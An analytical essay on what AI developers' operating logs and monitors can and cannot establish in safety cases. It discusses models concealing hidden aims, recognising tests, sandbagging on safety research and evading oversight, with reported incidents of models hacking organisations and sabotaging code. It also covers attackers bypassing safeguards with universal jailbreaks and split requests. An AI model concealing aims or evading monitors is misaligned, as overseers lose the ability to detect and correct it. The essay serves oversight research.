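The coding agent's developer holds the logs, defines what counts as a serious unauthorised action, decides which alerts are genuine, and earns more if the claim survives. Even if nobody lies, its conclusions can be biased in its favour, because each doubtful alert is judged by an employee who would rather it were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can affect safety cases that developers write themselves. The external reviewers found new concerns that affected how far Google DeepMind's argument applied.

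An independent reviewer therefore needs a fee that doesn't depend on the conclusion, access to the records behind the summary, and the right to publish a disagreement. These were rare in 2025. All 12 companies in SaferAI's assessment scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but to check only whether it had followed its procedures.

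OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is much better than sending a reviewer a finished report. But the company can end a voluntary pilot whenever it chooses, which is a good reason to require audits by law.

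Giving outside reviewers access to session logs carries two risks. The logs contain customers' code and sometimes their passwords, which remain even after names are removed, and a list of everything the monitor missed would help an attacker. Reviewers can reduce both risks by reading the logs on site and taking away only counts. They can also plant their own violations from test accounts to check the monitor's detection rate, which is the figure the developer has most reason to overstate.

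The cost of an outside review depends on what the reviewer examines. Suppose the developer's staff dismissed 1,000 alerts last month. If the reviewer rereads 300 of them at random and finds no genuine failures, there could be as many as eight among the other 700, at 95 per cent confidence. The indicator allows only six, so a sample of 300 is too small. Rereading all 1,000 at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's work, which a company with 20,000 sessions a day can afford. A full audit of a developer's argument, code and security would cost far more, and a small firm might need a narrower audit.

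Shared incident databases expose less, because a useful entry needs only the type of failure, its cause and the conditions, without any customer's files. They are useful to a safety case mainly as a source of triggers. If another company's agent loses track of early instructions in long sessions, the coding agent's developer should test for the same fault before a customer finds it. The EU code already requires signatories to follow incident databases, media reports and research papers. Databases would catch more faults if they included near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting these in AI. Requiring companies to report every near miss would create work for them and for the authorities, which supports starting with the narrow duty that Gailmard and colleagues recommend. If a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, publication can wait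 until the affected companies have fixed it.

Employees can provide a check with less effort, because they already see the dismissed alerts and the arguments over definitions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers as well as outside evaluators, and SB 53 includes whistleblower protections. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An employee who thinks the group is wrong needs a way to report the incident outside the company.

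## Claims that an operating record cannot establish

Even an auditor who read every log could not confirm every claim in a safety case. Confirming some claims, such as a failure rate of 1 in a billion, would take more sessions than anyone can run. For other claims, more sessions of the same kind would hardly help, because the log would look much the same whether the claim was true or false.

### Disasters that end the record

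Suppose the coding agent could put a harmful change into a code library that millions of computers install automatically. The developer has logged 600,000 sessions in which this never happened. Ordinary mistakes have cost customers an average of $10 a session, so the developer argues the expected harm is small. But if the harmful change would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening in any session, it adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each one. The developer would have a 94 per cent chance of never seeing it in 600,000 sessions. The argument assumes past harm is typical of future harm, which is false when one unseen event accounts for nearly all the expected cost.

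By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 30 million clean sessions, or about four years of use, to support a limit of 1 in 10 million. But if the true rate is 1 in 10 million, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one disaster during those four years. A developer can accept a few deleted databases while learning how often they occur, but collecting this record would probably cause the harm that the claim is supposed to rule out.

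The first disaster would also make it impossible to estimate a rate from later use, because customers would leave, governments would step in, and the developer would withdraw the agent or rebuild it. If every agent that causes a disaster leaves the market, the agents still on sale will all have records free of disasters, however dangerous such products are in general. In the most extreme case, the disaster would kill the people who read the logs, and philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

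The best reply is that disasters usually take several steps, and the early ones leave traces. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises an argument of this kind from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A model that set out to do harm would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and staff would probably detect at least one and could then prevent the harm. If a monitor catches 60 per cent of attempts and its misses are independent, a model that needs five attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of going undetected.

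A model that needs one attempt has a 40 per cent chance. Anthropic therefore limits this argument to threats it could reverse, and argues separately that it would probably stop irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that anyone could contain the damage once a copy was out. The coding agent's operating record can support claims about the early steps. To rule out the last step, the developer would do better to prevent the agent from publishing a library without a person's approval.

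### Attackers who adapt

Last quarter, people made 10,000 attempts to get the coding agent to write malicious software, and the monitor blocked 9,990 of them. The developer concludes that about 1 attempt in 1,000 will succeed next quarter. That conclusion assumes next quarter's attempts will resemble last quarter's, but attackers learn from refusals and copy whatever works. If the ten successes all used one trick and somebody publishes it, nearly all of the next 10,000 attempts may succeed, even though neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

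The average past session is a fair guide to the risk of accidents in the next one, because nobody is searching for the conditions in which the agent fails. Attackers do search for them, so a claim that the agent resists attack depends on the weakest point they can find. The developer is also most likely to miss the attacks that succeed, since a careful attacker can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests and has no reason to report that this worked.

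Rao and colleagues cite a proposal that monitoring should try to anticipate misuse instead of reacting to it. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for doing this are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

The developer can adapt too, which is the best argument for using the record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes classifiers that check requests in real time, rewards for people who find ways round them, and a search for widely available "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat the safeguards on almost any request. Records of this work can support claims about how much effort an attack takes and how long a weakness lasts. Suppose a new universal jailbreak for the coding agent appears every 60 days on average and the developer fixes it in 3 days.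 The safeguards can then be bypassed about 5 per cent of the time. That may stop an impulsive attacker, but one who can wait two months will probably get through.

Restricting access depends less on predicting how people will next try to get around safeguards. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find security flaws, and gave access to selected organisations. A developer that does this still has to trust those organisations to protect their accounts.

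### What would have happened without the model

Even a complete log cannot show that an agent gives attackers no real help, because that claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent, and the log records only what happened. If 12 customers asked the agent about malicious software and later carried out attacks, the agent may have saved them months of work or only told them what they would have found in an afternoon of searching. Developers usually support the claim by pointing out that nobody has traced an attack to the agent, but investigators seldom learn which tools an attacker used.

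Anthropic's February report similarly distinguishes between the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The added risk could be small just because a competitor's model is equally helpful, which can't be determined from Anthropic's logs.

Researchers can get the missing comparison from an experiment in which one group of volunteers has the agent and internet access, and another has only internet access. Both groups attempt a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. Suppose 12 of 50 people succeed with the agent and 9 of 50 succeed without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, but with groups this small, the agent's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point disadvantage to a 22-point advantage. To rule out an advantage of more than 5 points when about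 a fifth of people succeed either way, the researchers would need around 500 people in each group. Volunteers may also differ from real attackers in skill and persistence.

Capability tests are cheaper to run. If a model can't carry out any of the difficult steps in an attack, even with expert help, it probably can't help much with the whole attack. In February, Anthropic used such tests to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". For known weapons, where the model had a lot of relevant knowledge, the company relied on safeguards instead.

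Use after release can still be evidence of what a model cannot do, if people who discovered an ability would want to publicize it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from AI doing research by itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but it also considered evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A laboratory that had automated its research would have many reasons to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that none had. Months without news of a weapon are much weaker evidence, because a group building one would keep quiet.

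### Harms that reach everyone

Suppose programmers who rely on agents gradually get worse at spotting faults in code. Before agents were common, programmers missed 10 per cent of planted faults. Five years later, programmers who use agents and those who don't both miss 12 per cent. A developer comparing the two groups would find no difference and may conclude that agents are harmless.

That conclusion holds only if agents don't affect the second group, but programmers who never open an agent still read code that agents wrote, learn from colleagues who use them and take courses designed around them. If agents affect both groups equally, the comparison will show no effect, however large the harm. Comparing the 12 per cent with the earlier 10 per cent avoids this problem, but schools, programming languages and working hours also changed in those five years. A longer log would not supply a group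 without exposure, because it only adds more people who have been exposed to agents.

A developer's monitoring may not cover harms to society or the wider economy at all, since the definition of monitoring that Rao and colleagues use excludes measures of them.

A developer can create the missing comparison group by staggering the release. It could choose 100 of 200 firms at random, give them the agent a year before the others, and test programmers at all 200 before and after that year. This would work for effects that appear within a year and mostly stay inside a firm, but it would not measure the effects on people who train with agents from the age of 18. The study also has to start before release, because once nearly everyone has used agents, researchers can no longer recruit a group that hasn't or take baseline measurements.

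### Hidden dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A sound agent behaves well because it has no harmful aims. An agent with a hidden aim might behave equally well for as long as misbehaviour would probably be caught. Good conduct therefore supports the first explanation only to the extent that the second makes good conduct less likely:

odds after the record = odds before × P(clean record | sound) / P(clean record | hidden aim)

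Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the coding agent is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. A sound agent is practically certain to get through a month of 600,000 sessions without anything that looks like deliberate sabotage. If an agent with a hidden aim has a 99 per cent chance of doing the same, a clean month multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The odds rise to 9.09 to 1 and the assessor's confidence to 90.1 per cent.

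Everything depends on how well an agent with a hidden aim could conceal it:

| Chance that an agent with a hidden aim gets through a month without a visible slip | Confidence after one clean month | After twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 94.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that there is a new chance of a slip each month. An agent that waits for a particular opportunity, such as getting an administrator's password, belongs in the top row until that opportunity arises.

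In practice, an assessor doesn't know which row applies. Suppose the 10 per cent doubt is divided equally between a clumsy agent, which would eventually reveal itself, and a careful one, which wouldn't. A long clean record rules out the clumsy agent and raises confidence to 90/95, or about 95 per cent. Further clean sessions don't raise it any higher.

Tests before release have a related weakness, because models may recognise them as tests. UK AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell its test scenarios from records of real use. In its tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried of its own accord to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI doesn't consider this enough to conclude that they never would. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes research that translated models' internal activity into words. It found signs that the models suspected a test without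 saying so in 16 per cent of safety tests and 26 per cent of coding benchmarks, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary use.

The low figure for ordinary use supports using operating records as evidence. A model that misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test would have had many chances to do so, and somebody would probably have noticed. The record is therefore good evidence that the model's good behaviour isn't limited to tests, but poor evidence that the model would still behave well if it believed it was unmonitored or had more to gain.

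Better scores on tests of alignment (whether a model has the aims its developer intended) also don't establish that a new model is better aligned. The forum user mkatavic points out that the model may instead be better at hiding misalignment. The user would be more confident if developers wrote new tests for each generation and also ran them on older models.

### Anthropic's argument from wide use

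Anthropic has used an operating record to argue that its models have no hidden harmful aims. Its February report concerns sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions and so makes a catastrophe more likely. The argument runs as follows:

1. People had used Anthropic's earlier models very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work.
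2. If any of these models had consistently pursued harmful aims, warning signs would probably have appeared.
3. Nobody had seen such signs.
4. Anthropic's ordinary training therefore tends to produce models without such aims.
5. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so it was very unlikely to have them.

In terms of the likelihood calculation, Anthropic is saying that a hidden aim would put its models near the bottom of the table. As evidence, it reports that when its researchers trained models to lie about certain things, the models usually admitted it under questioning. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden objective and then needed a lot of further training to stop it from confessing. These models were weaker than Opus 4.6, but the results suggest that concealment is not easy for models.

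Anthropic says the argument can't show that all future models will be safe, because it requires experience with a similar model that is not much less capable. It also concedes that a model might behave well for months after release to avoid being caught, in which case good conduct would not be enough to show that it is safe. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for models of that time without some earlier, less successful attempt at concealment.

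Besides the operating record, Anthropic's case uses evidence from the model's training, which is the kind of evidence that Feakins and colleagues ask for. Anthropic says it avoided the very long or real-world tasks most likely to reward a model for seeking power. It also reports results from its own tests and argues that the model couldn't have hidden its aims during them. It considers none of these claims sufficient on its own.

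METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. But it thinks the changes since Opus 4.5 may have been too large for the older model's conduct to offer much assurance about the newer one. It is also "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. Anthropic's own tests give some reason for that doubt, since Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so.

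Two months later, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeats the argument but gives it less weight, because the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. This adjustment is right, because the same good conduct is weaker evidence about a model that is better at concealment. Suppose the 10 per cent doubt about a more capable model consists of 1 per cent for a clumsy agent and 9 per cent for a careful one. A long clean record can then raise confidence from 90 per cent to only 91, instead of 95.

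Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had also hidden their actions in rare cases. Anthropic saw this as a way of completing difficult tasks, not a sign of a wider aim. That is plausible, but February's argument relied on failed concealment to provide a warning, and these cases look like such a warning. In a post about the April report, Redwood Research bases its judgement that models at this level pose low risk on prior expectations, and does not treat the current assessments as critical. This fits the calculation, in which the assessor starts at 90 per cent and the record adds little.

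In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating to low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most important claim in Anthropic's risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine Anthropic's oversight. If that is true, a lack of visible misconduct is good evidence that there is little hidden misconduct. Many of the report's other claims also depend on this one, and thezvi says the report accepts this.

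The evidence for this claim comes largely from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and fail it on purpose. METR had called the February report's evidence on this point limited, because Anthropic hadn't used methods such as further training to bring out the model's full ability to conceal its actions. Such methods would not remove the circularity, but they would make deliberate failure much harder.

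Anthropic's monitoring also missed misconduct that nobody had tried to hide from it. As thezvi points out, the company learned that its models had hacked three organisations only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs. The incidents weaken the premise that Anthropic would have noticed if its models had hidden aims, though they don't show that the models had any. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring, so its later records should be better evidence than its earlier ones.

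The argument was reasonable for Opus 4.6 as part of a larger case, but it is less convincing for later models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an unreleased model. The public has never used that model, so it lacks the evidence that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 left out most evidence from after release so that the analysis could also apply to later models, which makes its approach more useful for a model that doesn't have an operating record yet.

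### Why bad news counts for more

An operating record that can't establish a claim may still provide strong evidence against it. In the earlier example, a clean month raised the assessor's confidence that the coding agent is sound from 90 to 90.1 per cent. That confidence would change far more if the agent deleted the monitor's logs and wrote false entries to cover the gap. If a sound agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something like this in a month, and an agent with a hidden aim has a 1 in 100 chance, the event is 100 times as likely from the agent with a hidden aim. The odds in favour of soundness would then fall from 9 to 1 to only 9 to 100, and the assessor's confidence would fall to about 8 per cent.

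The difference arises because both explanations predict a clean month, but only one makes sabotage at all likely. Similarly, one published jailbreak refutes the claim that nobody can get past the safeguards, and one attack that demonstrably depended on the agent refutes the claim that the agent gives attackers no real help. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one participant agrees that today's models are very unlikely to be scheming and wants research to focus on making sure people find out if this changes. Monitoring can realistically serve that purpose, even if years of clean logs can't show that a model is sound.

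But the asymmetry is useful only if failures leave a trace. An agent that deliberately does slightly worse work on safety research produces logs that seem to show only ordinary mistakes. An attacker who uses the agent for one innocent-looking step never appears in an incident report. Sometimes there is no log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, discusses a permission bypass at Anthropic after which the company couldn't confirm its account of events because it had no monitoring record to check. In such cases, the absence of reported failures is not evidence that the claim has survived a test.

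Finding some failures doesn't show how many remain. Anthropic's review found three hacks, but it can't rule out others outside the period, models and tests it covered. For a slow harm or a disaster, clear evidence against the safety claim may arrive too late to help anyone.

Explaining away every bad event also removes the asymmetry. If the developer classes each deception as overeagerness to finish a task, no event will count against the claim that the agent has no hidden aims. METR complains that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim. The coding agent's developer should specify this before release. For example, it might decide that one confirmed case of the agent falsifying logs makes the claim unsupported until outside investigators have found the cause.

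### Evidence from other sources

Experiments can create conditions that ordinary use may never produce. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in scenarios where they acted as autonomous agents. A result like this shows that a model can behave badly, but a well-behaved model may have recognised the experiment. Studying a model's internal activity can help to check for that, though such methods are new and cover only part of what happens inside a model. Each claim therefore needs a different combination of evidence:

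| Type of claim | What monitoring can show | What it cannot show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent will never cause a disaster | How often early steps occur and whether safeguards stop them | That the first disaster is unlikely enough to risk | Limits on access, recovery plans and tests of each safeguard |
| Attackers can't misuse the agent | Which attacks people have tried and how fast the developer responds | That nobody will find a new method | Attacks by paid experts, vetting of users and limits on access |
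| The agent gives attackers no real help | What people asked for and received | What they would have achieved without it | Randomised experiments and capability tests |
| Use causes no slow or widespread harm | Changes over time and differences between groups of users | How unexposed people would have fared | Measurements before release and randomly staggered access |
| The agent has no hidden harmful aims | Clumsy or frequent misconduct | The absence of an aim that the agent can conceal | Tests of its ability to conceal, study of its internals, experiments and limits on access |
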